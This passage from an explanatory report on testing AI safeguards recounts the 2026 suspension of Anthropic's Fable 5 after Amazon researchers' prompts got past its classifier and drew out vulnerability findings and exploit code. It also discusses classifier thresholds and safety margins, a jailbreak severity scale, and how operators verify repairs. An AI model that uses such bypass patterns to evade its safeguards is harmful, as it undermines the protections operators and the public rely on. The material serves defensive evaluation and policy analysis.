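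The earlier examples used 100,000 requests, 200 of them attacks. If the pipeline discards the draft before each retry, the first retry would answer about 700 more honest users on this traffic and release about five more harmful answers, or roughly 150 users helped for each harmful release. The second and third retries together would help about 24 users for each harmful release. With a single retry, keeping the draft instead of discarding it would help about 15 more users for each extra harmful release.

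A smaller test could easily miss the difference between keeping and discarding the draft. With 100 attack prompts, the same rates would give about nine harmful releases against five, a difference that might well be due to chance. Even 1,000 prompts provide less evidence than they seem to if most are variations on one attack, so the operator should also report results separately for each kind of attack.

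### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and lost the right to offer it freely three days later because of a disputed bypass. Amazon researchers' prompts had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to people familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States,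 including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes but no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

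Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). No technical findings from that evaluation appear to be public, so Anthropic's results can't be compared with official ones.

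Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the single exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Her opinion is useful as an outside reading, although Anthropic gave her the report.

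The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The letter also allowed his department to reimpose the controls.

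### What the 99% figure covers

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but no statement from the researchers seems to be available.

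The figure describes one known technique. The models in the purple experiments also did very well against the kind of attack they had trained on, then failed when the researchers adapted their attacks. Anthropic's classifier is a different kind of defence and may generalise better, but confirming that would require results from people trying to modify the Amazon technique.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same information as before. The classifier is still useful if a variation of the technique could reach Fable 5's greater abilities, because it keeps the user from them. But "blocked" here means only that Fable 5 didn't answer, so a test that scores released answers needs to record which model responded and what it said to show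 what the user obtained.

The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these false positives, so outsiders can't weigh the increase against the 99% figure.

### The safety margin

Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only Fable 5's safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and disguising a plainly harmful request lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. The disguised request would get past a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block it, but would also block harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.7.

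In a later post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
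| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow, with some false alarms |

The network administrator's work on the worm belongs in the last group, so Anthropic would consider it a mistake for the service to block her. The answers Amazon's researchers obtained were mostly low-risk, if other models really could find the same flaws.

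The case involved both of the failures that Kim and colleagues separated, one in enforcement and one in definition. The classifier failed to enforce Anthropic's boundary, since it let through requests that the company had meant to block. The more serious disagreement was over the definition of an unsafe answer. Better enforcement alone couldn't have settled it, because the company considered those answers routine defensive work and the government apparently considered them a security threat.

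A test report should therefore state whether each released answer falls inside the margin or beyond it. Counting every answer inside the margin as a serious breach would exaggerate the danger and discourage operators from having a margin. But the developer decides where the margin ends and has an incentive to place an embarrassing bypass inside it, so an outside grader should classify the answers, using the policy that the operator fixed before the test.

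### Grading the severity of a bypass

To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic proposed four criteria for grading jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has since published the scheme as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). As of late November 2026, Anthropic still called it an early draft.

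The table applies the criteria to the Amazon case, using the public accounts. The judgements in the last column are inferences from those accounts, not official scores.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output beyond what existing tools offer an attacker, especially an expert | None, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | More than one vulnerability, but apparently one kind of task |
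| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort or skill with language models between the technique and a working attack | Simple prompting, though only one result included exploit code |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Probably high, if ordinary defensive questions were enough |

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to find or repeat.

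This rule makes sense for information that anyone can already get. A jailbreak that reveals a well-known vulnerability helps nobody, though the same output would have been serious before the flaw became public. But the score depends heavily on which examples a report includes. A technique that produced only simple vulnerabilities in Amazon's test might produce harder ones elsewhere. To support a score of zero, a tester should try the technique on software with flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but its published account describes a comparison on the vulnerabilities in the report, not a search for harder ones.

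CNAS proposes different criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain the method. The second criterion is a useful addition because a trick that works for one answer may fail over the many steps of a real attack. CNAS also proposes that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from several companies. This would have addressed the main factual dispute in June if the agencies had shared their results.

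### From a report to a repair

An operator who receives a report of a bypass should first reproduce the bypass on the live configuration and note which model answers. Running the same request on other available models gives an early estimate of how much capability the bypass adds. If the gain is large, the operator may have to restrict access before a repair is ready. If it is small, the operator has time to test a new classifier properly, including on ordinary traffic.

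The operator should test the repair against the reported attack, variations by testers who know about the repair, and a fresh sample of harmless requests. The operator should also rerun the inheritance test, because changing the verifier can alter which second drafts pass.

Reports of bypasses will reach an operator faster if researchers know where to send them. Anthropic opened a programme for submitting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the most important channels around the clock. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, though some customers dislike this policy. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers use bounties or continuous testing to track risk over time, so they can tighten safeguards when bypasses become easier to find.

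Businesses that rely on a provider's model need a plan for losing access to it. On 12 June, businesses using Fable 5 lost access with at most a few hours' warning, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. A business can switch quickly to another model only if it has already tested its verifier, thresholds and retry limit with that model.
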